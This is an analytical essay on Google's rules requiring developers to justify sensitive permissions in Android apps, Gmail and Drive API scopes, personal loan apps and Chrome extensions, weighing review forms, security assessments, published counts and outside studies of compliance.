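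Google's current instructions, *Understanding location in the background permissions*, call for a video of 30 seconds or less. It must show the feature working in the background, the app's notice explaining how it uses location, and the Android box where the user grants the permission. Developers now know from the start that they need a video, whereas the makers of Zorin Connect had to find out from Google's staff. But a video proves only that the feature exists. It wouldn't show whether an app that warns parents when a child leaves school also sells the child's location.

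A developer may describe only one feature on the form, and Google rejects forms that list several, yet its approval applies to the whole app. Google gives the example of a family app that uses background location to alert parents when a child leaves an area and to tell users about nearby offers. It advises the developer to declare the alert, because safety counts as a significant benefit while convenience and personalization do not. Google would refuse a request made only for advertising, but in this app the offers get the same access without the developer having to justify them. This in effect leaves users to judge the offers from the app's notice, which must list every feature that needs background location.

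Google has been more careful about developers using other forms of access to avoid approval for background location. Android lets an app keep reading the location after the user switches to another app, as long as the user started the task and the app stops when the task ends. A navigation app can therefore give directions without background location access. If a developer uses this allowance in a way that amounts to background location access, the app needs the same approval as one that requests that access.

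### Files, installed apps, photos and accessibility services

Google's *Preview* of its permissions policy, published in April 2026, sets out the rules for four more kinds of access. All files access, the earlier example of a justification requirement, was part of Google's July 2020 policy update (Google, 2020).

| Access | Date | Test | Narrower alternative | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All files | July 2020 policy update, for apps built for Android 11 or later | Core functionality needs broad access to shared storage | Files the user chooses, or media files only | Form and access review |
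| List of installed apps | Applies to apps built for Android 11 or later | The app must know about, or work with, any app on the phone | Checking for specific apps | Form explaining the need |
| Photos and videos | Introduced October 2023, full compliance by 28 May 2025 | Core functionality needs more than Android's photo picker can provide | The photo picker | Form explaining why the picker is not enough |
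| Accessibility services | Latest change took effect 28 January 2026 | The app must not deceive users or get around Android's controls | More limited Android interfaces | Form and video, plus a notice and consent inside the app |

A list of installed apps can show that someone is pregnant or has a drinking problem, as Yu and colleagues point out. When they collected their data, up to early 2019, any app could get the list without a permission. They cite an earlier study in which more than half of 2,917 apps used the functions that produce it. Only a quarter of those apps did so in their own code, which suggests that most of the use came from advertising and other libraries. Google now requires the app itself to have a core purpose that involves launching, finding or working with other apps, which should exclude such uses. Google also forbids selling the list or sharing it for advertising.

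The form for photo access focuses on whether a narrower alternative would work. Android's photo picker shows users their pictures and gives the app only the ones they choose. According to Google's *Understanding restricted permissions with minimum scope alternatives*, a gallery app that manages the whole collection may need broader access. An app that has its own way of choosing pictures does not automatically qualify, and its developer must still explain why Android's picker won't do. This makes the developer's reason easier to check, because a reviewer can compare what the feature does with what the picker provides, while an app's main purpose may be hard to determine.

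Google's test for accessibility services is looser, even though these services can give an app control of the screen. Google permits them in many kinds of apps, not only those for disabled people. Apps that directly support people with disabilities can skip the extra notice and consent, while others must notify users, get their consent and file a form with a video. All apps must use more limited interfaces where possible. Google bans a few uses outright, including recording phone call audio. Its January 2026 update also reinforced a ban relevant to AI agents, on apps using accessibility services to plan and carry out actions on their own.

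### New rules for contacts and precise location

In April 2026 Google extended the photo rule's approach to contacts. *Boosting user privacy and business protection with updated Play policies* announced a contact picker, which lets a user share chosen contacts instead of the whole address book. Apps built for Android 17 or later may ask for the address book only if the picker isn't enough for their core functionality. The rule was due to take effect on 28 October 2026, but Google's *Policy Deadlines* now gives the date as 27 January 2027.

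On the form, developers must state which feature needs the contacts and why the picker is not sufficient. They choose the feature from a list of uses, such as backup, call screening and finding friends who already use the app. The list also includes letting a user select a contact, for example to invite a friend, which Google normally refuses under its guidance. A developer who ticks the most accurate box may therefore reveal that the app doesn't need the permission, and a dishonest developer can't assume that every box leads to approval.

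A picker is a fair alternative only if it gives the app the data it needs. On older versions of Android, choosing a contact gives the app a name but no phone number or email address, according to *Google Play Contacts Policy 2027 for Capacitor* (robingenz, 2026), a guide from a company that sells tools to app developers. The app can avoid the problem by asking the user to pick one phone number or email address instead of a whole contact. That works without the permission on every version, but the developer has to know about it and redesign the feature.

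On the same date, Google will also start asking the developers of some apps that read location only while the user has them open to justify that access. Its earlier rule covered location in the background. Android 17 has a location button that gives an app the user's precise position for a single task, such as finding a shop, and apps built for Android 17 must use it for such tasks. A developer who wants wider access to precise location must file a form explaining why neither the button nor an approximate location is enough, according to Google's policy timeline.

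On 29 October 2026 Google announced two more forms, both due in August 2027. They cover access to other devices on a user's local network and a new permission to manage contacts. Developers must again show that Android's pickers are insufficient.

### Reasons for reading Gmail and Drive

A scope is a permission over data in an online account, such as the right to read a user's email. Google calls the widest ones restricted scopes, and Leviathan Security's *Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA)* lists access to Gmail and Google Drive among them. The rules began with Gmail. *Elevating user trust in our API ecosystem* (Wen, 2018), published on 8 October 2018, the day Google announced its restrictions on texts and calls, said that only certain kinds of programs would be able to read consumers' mail. A program could use someone's emailed receipts to track their expenses for them, but could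 not combine the receipts into market research for another company.

Google requires a fuller written justification for restricted scopes than for background location. Under Google's *Restricted scope verification*, a developer must declare every scope the program uses, choose a permitted type of program, describe how it will use the restricted scopes and explain "why more limited scopes aren't sufficient". The developer of a program that only sends email, for example, should not request permission to read it. The video must show the user granting access and how the program uses each sensitive or restricted scope, so a developer can't use one good feature to justify the other scopes. Google estimates that the review takes six weeks for restricted scopes, compared with ten business days for the less powerful "sensitive" ones.

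Google exempts programs for personal use or internal use within an organization. For other programs that can reach restricted data through a server, the last step is a security assessment by an outside firm. The developer must repeat this assessment at least once a year. Google's *Security Assessment* explains that the level of testing depends on the number of users and the scopes, among other things. Tier 3 is more demanding than Tier 2.

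The assessment tests whether the program handles data securely and can delete it on request, not whether the program needs the data. TAC Security's *Statement of Validation* (2025) certifies that Mailmeteor, an email tool, meets "application security requirements". Wallström, in *We Passed Google's CASA Security Audit*, describes how a startup called OAIZ had to satisfy 72 requirements to pass Tier 2. The first scan found four low-severity problems and eight informational points, mostly about web security settings. Google's staff had already asked why OAIZ needed the scopes. A program could be very secure and still read far more mail than it needs, so only Google's own review protects users against programs that request too much access.

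Even as a test of security, the assessment is limited. Nielsen (2025), who makes the desktop email program MailMate, points out in *MailMate passed the CASA tier 2 security assessment (hurrah?)* that the developer controls which code the assessor sees. Nielsen adds that a developer could replace all of the code afterwards without affecting the program's status until the next yearly assessment. Lei and colleagues showed the same weakness in Google Play's review.

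### What the assessment costs

In 2018 Wen told developers to expect a fee of $15,000 to $75,000 or more, whether or not they passed. The fee went to the assessor, not Google. The Register's *Google's stunning plan to avoid apps slurping Gmail inboxes* (2019) reported that developers could choose between only two approved firms.

The price has fallen since then. MailMate's first assessment, in 2024, was free. By April 2025 Nielsen would have had to pay $540 to $1,800 through Google's preferred partner, or $1,800 to $6,300 without Google's negotiated discount. TAC Security's *ESOF AppSec ADA CASA FAQs* lists the same discounted prices for Tier 2 and $4,500 for Tier 3. The $540 price is about 96% below the bottom of the 2018 range, although the tests have changed too.

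Small developers reacted in several ways:

- **Some closed products.** GMass, which makes an email tool for Gmail, decided to pay for its main product but to shut down a smaller one, Wordzen. It also reported that IFTTT, a popular automation service, was cutting back its Gmail features.
- **Some expected to close.** The company behind Leave Me Alone, a tool for unsubscribing from mailing lists, told The Register that it would probably have to shut down or drop Gmail users.
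- **Some got stuck.** A first-time developer with no revenue wrote in *How to pass Google's Tier 3 CASA assessment* (2024) that a $3,600 yearly fee was blocking an almost finished app that used Drive.
- **Some looked for a way around the assessment.** Nielsen told Google that he was unlikely to repeat it and explained to MailMate's users how to connect with a special password instead. The program would still reach their mail, but without Google's approval.

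These accounts come mostly from people with a complaint, so they don't show how many developers gave up. They do show that Google could take time to cut off access. GMass' *Live Updates on the Google OAuth verification process and security audit* reported in January 2020 that Wordzen still had full access to Gmail despite skipping the assessment. Outdated prices may also put some developers off. As late as March 2026, loknload wrote in *What happened to local app Gmail API access* of having read that assessments typically cost more than $10,000, and called this "just not feasible" for a small app.

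The fee can also reduce over-requests, even though the assessment doesn't test for them, because it gives developers a strong incentive to look for narrower access. In *CASA Assessment* (Temple, 2026), the developer expected to pay at least $675 for each of two small apps. Another developer replied that a program can often use a less powerful scope and avoid the assessment. Temple had already looked for a workaround, however, and still faced the fee. A flat fee is the same for a developer who asked for too much and one who needs the data but earns little from the app. It may push out the second and barely affect a large company that could manage with less data.

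The head of the company behind Leave Me Alone suggested to The Register that Google offer more specific permissions instead. An unsubscribing tool could then request access to less than a whole mailbox. This would address the lack of narrower options that leads to many broad requests, as the contact and photo pickers do on phones.

### Google's yearly counts

Google publishes a yearly figure for apps it stopped from getting too much access. The figures come from *How we fought bad apps and bad actors in 2022* (2023), *How we fought bad apps and bad actors in 2023* (2024) and the reports for 2024 and 2025.

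| Period | What Google counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | Submitted apps that it kept from unnecessary use of sensitive permissions | About 500,000 |
| 2023 | Submissions that it rejected or got corrected to ensure proper use of sensitive permissions | Almost 200,000 |
| 2024 | Apps that it kept from excessive or unnecessary access to sensitive user data | 1.3 million |
| 2025 | Apps that it kept from excessive access to sensitive user data | Over 255,000 |

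The number rose more than sixfold in 2024 and then fell by about 80%. Developers' behaviour probably didn't change that much in two years. Google referred to submissions and sensitive permissions in 2023, but to apps and sensitive data from 2024, so the later figures may include other kinds of violation. An app submitted three times could also count three times under the 2023 wording and once under the later wording. The deadlines for the photo rule may have added to the 2024 figure, but Google doesn't break the numbers down by permission.

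A general decline in bad apps doesn't explain the fall in 2025 either. The total number of rule-breaking apps that Google kept out of the store fell by about 26%, from 2.36 million to 1.75 million, while the number kept from excessive access fell three times as steeply. In its report for 2024, Google credited its technology with stopping more bad apps than ever. A year later, it cited the lower total as a sign that its protections were discouraging bad developers. Either explanation could be right, but we can't judge whether the rules are working from a figure that Google counts as success whether it rises or falls.

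The deeper problem is that the number of refusals depends on both how many apps ask for too much and what share of them Google catches. Suppose 300,000 apps asked for too much in 2025 and Google caught 85% of them. It would have stopped 255,000 and missed 45,000. If just over a million had asked for too much and Google had caught a quarter, it would also have stopped 255,000 but missed 765,000. Google would publish the same figure in both cases, although the second leaves 17 times as many of these apps in the store.

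The count of refusals leaves out some of the best results. Google now warns developers about sensitive permissions while they are still writing code, and it checks for common problems before they submit an app. If a developer removes a permission in response, Google has nothing to refuse. Google's 2023 report also describes work with the makers of 31 libraries to limit their access to data, which affected more than 790,000 apps. This work could reduce access in all of those apps without any refusals. The count can also include mistakes, such as the refusal of KDE Connect in 2019.

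To estimate what remains, researchers would have to check whether each app in a random sample from the store needs its access. They could also compare apps before and after a rule. For access to the list of installed apps, Yu and colleagues' data could provide the earlier figures, and the later ones would come from the manifests of current apps, which show whether they request the full list. But the store's rule applies to apps built for Android 11 or later, and Android itself requires those same apps to have a permission to see the full list. A fall in access on Google Play could therefore come from the operating system, the store's form or both. As with the rule on texts and calls, a comparison with other Android stores would help separate the two effects.

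## Loan apps and a ban that was not checked

Google's rule for personal loan apps is simpler than its rules on texts or location. Since 31 May 2023, these apps may not request certain permissions for any reason. In a study of apps collected in July 2025, more than 40% of the government-approved loan apps from five countries still requested at least one of these permissions.

### How a contact list works as collateral

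Loan apps lend small sums within minutes, often to people who can't get a bank loan. *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (2022), based on interviews with borrowers in India, found that several apps required access to photos, contacts, location and texts about money. One borrower compared this to pledging gold for a gold loan. A contact list can serve as collateral because the lender can threaten to shame the borrower in front of everyone on it. Some lenders did this over debts as small as 2,000 rupees (about $27). They analysed contact lists to guess who was close to the borrower, sometimes wrongly, and harassed those people. One man said he lost friends and his job after a lender sent his photo and details of his debt to friends and family.

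The Irish Times' *Google cracks down on predatory loan apps* (2023) reported that borrowers in places such as India and Mexico said lenders had also blackmailed them with incriminating or doctored photos.

The permission box does little to prevent any of this. For *(Mis-)Informed Consent*, researchers interviewed 34 factory workers in Lahore who had trouble reading text-heavy screens, and 85% did not understand basic app permissions. Borrowers who understand the permissions may still accept them, because the app will not lend otherwise. Borrowers also cannot consent for the people in their address books, who may receive threats from an app they have never installed.

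### A ban that no reason can lift

Google announced the ban in April 2023. Android Authority's *Personal loan apps will get less predatory* (2023) quoted a list of six permissions, and Google's *Financial Services* now lists eight: reading shared storage, changing shared storage, reading images, reading videos, and accessing contacts, precise location, the phone's own numbers, and the list of installed apps. The ban applies to lenders, apps that connect borrowers with lenders, loan calculators and guides, and apps that pay out wages early, but not to mortgage or car loan apps.

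Lenders must fill in a form about their financial features, and in seven countries they must also meet local requirements, such as supplying a licence. But the policy gives them no way to argue for a banned permission.

Loan app developers would have had plenty of arguments for the access they wanted. In late 2023 the security company ESET described 18 malicious loan apps whose privacy policies gave a reason for nearly every kind of access. The table lists some of those reasons, along with less intrusive ways to do the same job.

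| Access | Reason the apps gave | Less intrusive way | On Google's list of eight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos and other media | To conduct a risk assessment | The borrower chooses which files to share | Yes |
| Storage | To help submit documents | The borrower chooses which files to share | Yes |
| Texts | To identify the borrower | Photos of an ID card, which the apps already collected | No |
| Calendar | To schedule payment reminders | A calendar invitation by email | No |
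| Call log | To confirm that the app is on the borrower's own phone | A code sent by text, which the apps typically already used | No |

A reviewer could reject most of these reasons by asking about narrower alternatives. "Risk assessment" is harder to reject because it may be true. A lender can use contacts to judge whether a borrower will repay, then use the same contacts to make threats if the borrower doesn't. The lender could therefore give this reason truthfully at review, and it still wouldn't protect borrowers afterwards.

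A flat ban avoids that problem and restricts honest lenders fairly little. Borrowers can still choose a payslip or a guarantor's number to share, and the ban doesn't cover approximate location.

The ban should also be easy to enforce, because a developer can't get a banned permission without listing it in the manifest, where Google can see it. Other rules for lenders are much harder to check. For example, Google bans personal loans that must be repaid in full within 60 days. The apps ESET analysed advertised terms of 91 days or more, but their customers complained of having five or seven days to repay.

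### What the five-country study checked

Akanji, Egele and Stringhini tested the ban in *The Cost of Convenience*. They collected 435 Android loan apps from Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines, whose regulators publish registers of lenders. Most of the apps had a regulator's approval and were on Google Play. Regulators had struck off the rest, which the researchers found in archives and on download sites.

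Google's list names Android permissions, so the researchers could compare it directly with an app's manifest. National rules usually describe data in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into permissions. Two Android security experts first did this by hand, which took several hours per country. The researchers then gave the regulations to three language models and asked which kinds of data each regulation banned outright, which it allowed with consent, and which permissions matched. GPT-4o Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 found every banned kind of data that the experts had found, while Grok 3 missed several. After an expert review, the researchers combined the output of the two better models into the final lists. Nigeria's ban on files, contacts and call logs became a list of 12 permissions.

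Kenya's rule, as the study summarizes it, forbids using contacts to collect debts. The researchers made a judgment call and treated it as a ban on asking for contacts at all, so a Kenyan app could fail their check without breaking the rule as written. The figures for Google's ban don't have this problem.

The apps then went through three checks:

1. **Manifest.** Software compared each app's permissions with Google's list, with the list for its own country, and with a combined list of everything that Google or any of the countries banned.
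2. **Code.** For apps that failed on the combined list, software looked for functions that read the data, and for a path by which the app could send it over the internet.
3. **Behaviour.** The researchers ran the apps that had such a path on a test phone, granted the permissions and recorded what the apps sent.

### What it found

The paper's totals vary slightly from passage to passage. These figures come from its results table and cover approved apps only.

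| Country | Apps analysed | Asked for a permission Google bans | Asked for a permission the country bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 52 | 26 (50.0%) | 0 |
| Kenya | 32 | 15 (46.9%) | 13 (40.6%) |
| Nigeria | 189 | 69 (36.5%) | 92 (48.7%) |
| Pakistan | 11 | 9 (81.8%) | 9 (81.8%) |
| Philippines | 55 | 28 (50.9%) | 27 (49.1%) |
| **Total** | **339** | **147 (43.4%)** | **141 (41.6%)** |

No app broke Indonesia's own rules, because they allow any access with the user's consent. Across the five countries, 178 approved apps (just over half) broke Google's rule, their own country's rule or both. The paper gives more prominence to the 251 apps (74%) that failed on the combined list. But 73 of those broke no rule that applied to them, because the permissions they failed on were banned only in other countries.

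A banned permission doesn't always mean that a lender is collecting material for threats. Of the 26 Indonesian apps that broke Google's rule, 21 requested precise location and only 4 requested contacts. Some requests may be leftovers that developers forgot to delete, a mistake Felt and colleagues had found in 2011.

The later checks help show which apps used their access. On the combined list, 317 apps failed, including those that regulators had struck off, and 166 of the 317 had a plausible path for sending sensitive data. These apps could most often send location (59 apps) or stored files (46), and 14 could send contacts.

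Of the 166 apps, 148 ran on the test phone, and 37 of those sent sensitive data as soon as they had permission, before the user had registered or applied for anything. Most (29) sent the phone's location, two sent the full list of installed apps, and six sent that list along with contacts, texts and details of photos. Many apps also shut down or stopped working if the tester refused a permission.

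The tests ended at registration because going further would have required real identity documents, so they would have missed anything an app sent later, when a borrower applied for a loan or fell behind on repayments. They also could not show what the lenders did with the data.

The researchers reported the 251 approved apps to Google, which confirmed that it had removed 93. Even if all 93 were among the 147 apps that broke Google's ban, 54 of the 147 were still in the store at that point.

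It is unclear how many users the removals affected. The abstract says the 93 removed apps had more than 300 million installations, but the introduction gives that figure for all the apps that broke the rules. If the introduction is right, the removed apps account for only some of those installations. Installations also overstate the number of people, since borrowers often use several of these apps. One person in the Indian study had loans from four apps at once.

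### The check that was missing

A simple program could have found all 147. It would reject any personal loan app whose manifest contains any of the eight permissions. Google had both pieces of information, because developers declare their financial features and Play Console already reads the manifest of every new version.

A dishonest developer could avoid the check by hiding that the app offers loans, but that would explain few of these cases, because the apps were on public registers of lenders and Google asks for proof of the lender's registration or licence in all five countries. A check at upload would also miss apps that had not been updated since the ban began. ESET found that most of the apps it reported were still on Google Play with their broad permissions after 31 May 2023. Google would also have needed to scan the whole store once, doing the same work the researchers did for their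 sample.

Akanji and colleagues infer that Google relied on developers' own statements and on complaints. The removals fit that explanation. Google took down 17 of the 18 apps ESET reported, which by then had more than 12 million downloads. The developer of the remaining app changed its permissions and functions, and it stayed. Two years later, Google removed dozens more apps after outsiders sent it a list.

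Regulators missed the same evidence. Nigeria bans lenders from reading contacts, files and call logs, but almost half of the approved Nigerian apps asked for at least one permission the country bans. In general, approval was a weak guide to an app's permissions, since 43.4% of approved apps asked for something Google bans, compared with 47.8% of the apps regulators had struck off. The registers also don't record which version of an app the regulator saw, so an outsider can't tell whether it is the one in the store.

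### Call logs in place of contacts

Even a perfect check against the eight permissions would leave a gap, because call logs aren't among them. A lender that has lost access to contacts can ask for the call log instead. The log shows whom the borrower has phoned recently, so it may be a better guide to close friends and relatives than an address book that also includes plumbers and old colleagues.

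At least 25 approved apps, 23 in Nigeria and two in Kenya, could have done this. They asked to read the call log but requested none of the permissions Google bans for lenders. There may be more, because the count leaves out apps that also broke the ban.

*The Cost of Convenience* describes call logs as something Google permits, which is true only if the loan-app ban is read alone. The same policy refers lenders to Google's general rules on permissions, and the 2019 rule lists no permitted use for lending. Google also refuses "social graph and personality profiling", which would cover working out who matters to a borrower.

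One exception could still apply to the 25 apps. Until 27 January 2027, an app may read the call log to verify a new user's number by phone call, and lenders need to verify numbers. The other exceptions fit badly, because a lender isn't a caller ID or backup service, and the exception for financial transactions by text covers only text permissions.

So Google may have approved some of these apps, and the manifest can't show which. Google could check the declaration forms, but outsiders would have to examine the code to see how much of the call log each app uses. An app that verifies a phone number needs to find only one recent call, while a lender mapping someone's relationships needs the whole log. The study's breakdown of data that apps could send has no separate entry for call logs, so it shows that the apps asked for access, but not that they misused it. Even so, an approved app would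 have the same access as one built to misuse the log.

This will be much easier to check once the exception ends, because a loan app that asks for the call log will have no apparent permitted use, and a program could flag it from the manifest alone. Google could get the same result by adding call logs to the list of eight, as Akanji and colleagues recommend. They also propose banning everything on their combined list, including texts. That could hurt lenders who use texts from banks to assess applicants with no credit history. But 88 of the 339 approved apps asked for nothing on the combined list, so lending without any of this access is at least possible.

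### Changes since the study

Nigeria's consumer protection agency told the researchers that it was working with Google on the apps they had reported. Google's own changes have mostly concerned who may lend. Since 30 October 2025, Google has required new loan apps in India to be on the central bank's list of approved lending apps. Existing apps had until 28 January 2026. Loan apps in Thailand must now show the lender's name, the maximum interest rate and all fees in the store. These rules should make it harder for unlicensed lenders to get into the store. They do less about permissions, given how many approved apps in the other five countries broke the ban.

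A change to Play Console comes closer to the missing check. Help Net Security's *Google Play is changing how Android apps access your contacts and location* reported that, from 27 October 2026, Google planned to flag possible problems with contact and location permissions before developers submit an app for review. Google has since postponed the contacts rule to January 2027, and may have moved the checks too. The checks would cover contacts and precise location, but not the banned access to photos, storage, phone numbers or installed apps. Their warnings would help developers who have made a mistake, but a lender who wants contacts in order to make threats will ignore them, so Google would still have to refuse the app.

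## The Chrome Web Store's narrowest-permission rule and its results

Google bans eight specific permissions outright for loan apps, but its rule for Chrome extensions covers every permission an extension requests, and the reviewer has to decide whether the developer could have managed with less. Google had long encouraged extension developers to keep their requests small. As part of Project Strobe, it made this a requirement from 15 October 2019 and warned that it would reject or remove extensions that broke the rule.

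### The rule and the form

Google's *Program Policies* require developers to request "the narrowest permissions necessary" for the features their extension offers. If two permissions would work, the developer must choose the one that gives less access. Developers may not "future proof" an extension by requesting a permission for a feature they haven't built yet. Each extension must also have a single, narrow purpose. This stops a developer from combining an email notifier with a news reader, for example, and using each half to justify permissions for the whole.

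Extension developers, like developers of early Android apps, have an incentive to ask for every permission at the start, which the ban on future proofing works against. When an update adds a permission that carries a warning, Chrome turns the extension off until the user accepts it. Maddock, in *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, describes losing those users within days of such an update, compared with about 700 uninstalls on an average day. Many of the 50,000 had probably stopped using the extension anyway. Picazo-Sanchez, Ortiz-Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Are chrome extensions compliant with the spirit of least privilege?*, point out that an extension with an unused permission can start using it in a later update without a new warning.

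At first Google only suggested that developers explain their permissions, either in the store listing or on a page inside the extension. It introduced a form for this on 6 February 2020, almost four months after the rule. In *Announcement*, Vincent (2020) wrote on Google's behalf that developers would have to state their extension's single purpose in the developer dashboard and justify each permission in its manifest by explaining how the extension used it and which feature depended on it. Vincent had spent a lot of time working out developers' intentions from their code, and expected the written reasons to spare reviewers that work. One developer complained that the fields became compulsory on the day they appeared, so anyone with an urgent bug fix had to fill them in first.

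Scratch Addons, an extension for the Scratch programming website, publishes its answers to the form. The table summarizes three of them and adds what a reviewer could check.

| Permission | Reason given | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Host permission | To get information from the Scratch website and run scripts on it | Whether the manifest names any other site |
| Cookies | To read one named cookie that Scratch requires with certain requests | Whether the code reads any other cookie |
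| Observing web requests | To detect pages that don't exist | Whether the code looks at anything besides the error status |

These are good reasons because they are specific enough for a reviewer to prove them wrong. But on the form, as Vincent described it, developers explain what a permission is for without having to explain why something narrower would not be enough, which is the central question of the rule. On Google's forms for photos, contacts and Gmail, developers have to explain both.

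### Reading one page or every page

A host permission is an extension's right to read or change pages on named websites, or on all of them. Suppose an extension counts the words on a page when the user clicks its button. The developer could build it in two ways:

- **With a host permission for all sites.** The extension can read and change every page the user opens, including webmail and online banking, whether or not the user clicks the button.
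- **With activeTab.** This permission gives the extension temporary access to the current tab when the user clicks. Google's *Troubleshooting Chrome Web Store violations* stresses that it gives no "passive access" to whatever the user is looking at.

The user gets the same word count either way, so the rule requires activeTab. But as with the login-code app, the developer of the first version could give a true reason for the access, and the code would use that access. The reviewer would have to know about activeTab and ask why the developer hadn't chosen it.

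Other extensions do need more access. A spelling checker that underlines mistakes as people type has to work on any site without a click. A price tracker for a single shop may also need to run without a click, but only on that shop's pages.

A check for redundant permissions can lead a developer to remove the safer one. If a developer requests both activeTab and access to all sites, Google's guidance treats activeTab as unnecessary because the wider permission already covers it. The developer could fix the redundancy by deleting activeTab, which would leave the extension with just as much access as before.

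Google also discourages wide access by making it slower to get. In October 2018, a year before the rule took effect, Google announced on the Chromium Blog that extensions with powerful permissions would get an additional review. According to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*, most reviews take a few days but some take weeks, and requesting access to all sites can lengthen them. The dashboard warns developers about this before they submit. PicPerf's *Avoiding a "Host Permission" Review Delay When Publishing a Chrome Extension* describes how the warning led the developer of a very simple extension to restructure it.

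The threat of a delay can therefore change a design before any reviewer sees it. It has less effect on someone who wants to harvest browsing data and is willing to wait. The threat is also weaker if everyone has to wait. In April, Benz (2026) apologized to developers on Google's behalf in *PSA* because a surge of new extensions had slowed reviews.

### Refusals over "unused" permissions

Google gives two common reasons for judging an extension's permissions excessive. Either the extension requests a permission it doesn't use, or it uses one that its features don't require. Software can detect the first problem much more easily than the second.

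Google uses both software and human reviewers to check extensions, and it periodically rechecks published ones. For a minor violation, it typically gives the developer 7 to 30 days to fix the problem. For a more serious one, it removes the extension from the store immediately. If the developer still hasn't fixed the problem after several weeks, Chrome turns the extension off for existing users, who can turn it back on.

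A developer who writes as lgug2z had maintained an extension for three years when Google objected that it requested the cookies permission "without using it". The extension's requests to the developer's own website relied on the cookie that the site set when a user logged in. The developer explained this in an appeal, which Google rejected. The developer then added a few lines of code that read the login cookie and printed it to a log, which served no purpose for the user. Google accepted the extension after this change.

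Google may have been right about the permission. It lets an extension call functions that read and change cookies, and the code lgug2z published called none of them. A browser can attach a login cookie to a request on its own, so the extension may have worked just as well without the permission. If so, Google did not explain this to the developer in the refusal email or during the failed appeal. The outcome was worse than doing nothing, because the extension kept its access and now read a login cookie it had not read before. When a store checks only whether the code uses a permission, a developer can pass by adding a pointless use.

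Other developers had better luck, though their cases show the same weakness in Google's explanations:

- Rob H (2021), in *Rejected for "not using" the cookies permission*, received the same objection about an extension whose code did call the cookie functions. Google gave two weeks' notice and resolved the matter within hours of an appeal.
- Incarnae (2025), in *Extension Rejected for “Unused storage Permission”*, asked for help over a permission that the extension was using. A Google employee looked at internal records and found that the real problem was a different permission. The employee agreed that the email seemed to be a mistake.
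- In May 2020, Google rejected two well-known extensions, Pushbullet and Join, before approving both. Mehrotra, writing for XDA Developers, quoted an apology to developers for not providing "more actionable rejections".

Rob H also pointed out that the extension could have done the same job without the permission by moving some of the work to a server, but the developer would then have had to pay for a server to support a free extension. Google's rule requires the permission with the least access among those that "could be used" to build a feature. It doesn't specify whether an alternative still counts if it costs money or sends the user's data to a server that the original design didn't need.

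These cases are a poor guide to how often Google's refusals are mistaken, because developers rarely post about a refusal they agree with. *"This extension violates the Chrome Web Store policy." error* (2022), a post in Google's help forum, is an exception. A company whose extension Google had flagged for an unneeded permission said it removed the permission and got the new version approved. It was posting to ask why Chrome kept disabling the corrected version.

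### Reasons that users never see

Users can't read what developers write on the form. When Vincent announced it, one user asked to see developers' reasons before installing an extension. Vincent answered that Google had no plans to publish them but that nothing was "set in stone". Google later decided to show users what data each extension collects. SecurityWeek reported that this would start in January 2021, with information supplied by the developer. The disclosures don't explain why an extension needs each permission.

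The update that lost Maddock 50,000 users shows why developers might want the store to publish their reasons for requesting permissions. Maddock's extension had to open two pop-up windows from one website, and Chrome's pop-up blocker stopped one of them. The only permission that would help also covered settings for the camera, microphone and location. Chrome's warning listed these but didn't mention pop-ups. Maddock had already given Google the real reason and wanted users to see it too, but admitted that developers could always "stretch the truth".

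The loss of users then led Maddock to make the permission optional, so that the extension requested it only when needed. Google had already approved the wider version, perhaps correctly, because Chrome offered nothing narrower for pop-ups.

Published reasons could also correct some mistaken suspicions. *Apples and Oranges* examined a month of complaints about Android permissions from late 2013. One person demanded to know why a banking app had to take pictures, not realizing that the app used them to process cheques. One line from the developer would have answered that. But because even an unchecked reason makes people more likely to accept a request, Google would have to verify the reasons it published.

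### What the code scans found

Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues downloaded 136,018 browser extensions in December 2019, two months after the rule took effect. To learn which functions each permission unlocked, they generated test extensions with different combinations of permissions and recorded which functions ran. They then searched the code of every downloaded extension for calls to those functions, and counted an extension as potentially over-privileged if it listed even one permission without a matching call.

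According to the paper's results table, 80,470 extensions (59.2%) failed this test, though the abstract gives a slightly different share. Users had downloaded these extensions more than 900 million times. Some of the unused permissions were powerful. Of the 18,991 extensions that requested access to cookies, 12,174 never called the cookie functions. Another 3,139 had an unused permission that would let them disable or uninstall the user's other extensions.

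Much of the excess probably came from confusion. The most common unnecessary permission was "tabs", which 56,463 extensions requested. Despite the permission's name, extensions can use most of Chrome's tab functions without it. They need it only to see details such as a tab's address and title. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues also found 11,563 extensions that both had unused permissions and called functions they had no permission to use. Someone trying to collect as much data as possible would be unlikely to make the second mistake, since those calls usually fail.

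The 59.2% figure could be too high because the scan could miss calls that an extension hid or assembled while running. Just under 33,000 of the extensions had settings that allowed one common way of doing this. Even if the scan wrongly flagged all of these, at least 47,000 others, or 35% of the total, would still have had an unused permission. Other kinds of hidden code could lower the figure further. The scan may also have misjudged activeTab, the permission it flagged second most often, because activeTab has no functions of its own and works through others, such as those that insert a script into a page.

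In another way the figure is too low, because the researchers automatically passed any extension that requested only access to websites, however many sites it named. The word counter with access to every page would have passed. The scan therefore leaves out what may be the most serious over-request an extension can make, which is access to more websites than it needs.

When Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues repeated the scan six months later, the number of extensions with an unused cookies permission had fallen by about 7%, from 12,174 to 11,352, while the number with an unneeded tabs permission had barely changed. They did not give the total number of extensions in the second scan, so we can't tell whether the share of extensions with these unneeded permissions fell.

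Both scans took place after the rule took effect, so they can't measure what it changed. The 2014 scan of popular extensions can't serve as a baseline because it covered a different sample and only part of the code. The second scan, about four months after the form was introduced, does show that the form did not quickly eliminate unused permissions. Developers probably saw the form only when they next submitted an update, and many extensions go a long time without one.

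The scan took an average of two seconds per extension on a laptop. The researchers suggested that Google run it on every submission and tell the developer what to fix. Because the scan can make errors, a warning would be safer than an automatic refusal.

### The most popular extensions in 2025

*Analysis of insecure configurations in Chrome Web Store extensions* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2025) audited the 287 extensions in its collection that had at least 500,000 users each. It reported that 36.84% requested at least one permission their code did not use.

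That percentage can't refer to all 287 extensions, because 105 would be 36.6% and 106 would be 36.9%. It matches 105 out of 285, which would make sense if the researchers couldn't analyse two extensions. It also matches 21 of the 57 extensions they checked by hand to test their software. If it comes from that smaller group, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 49%.

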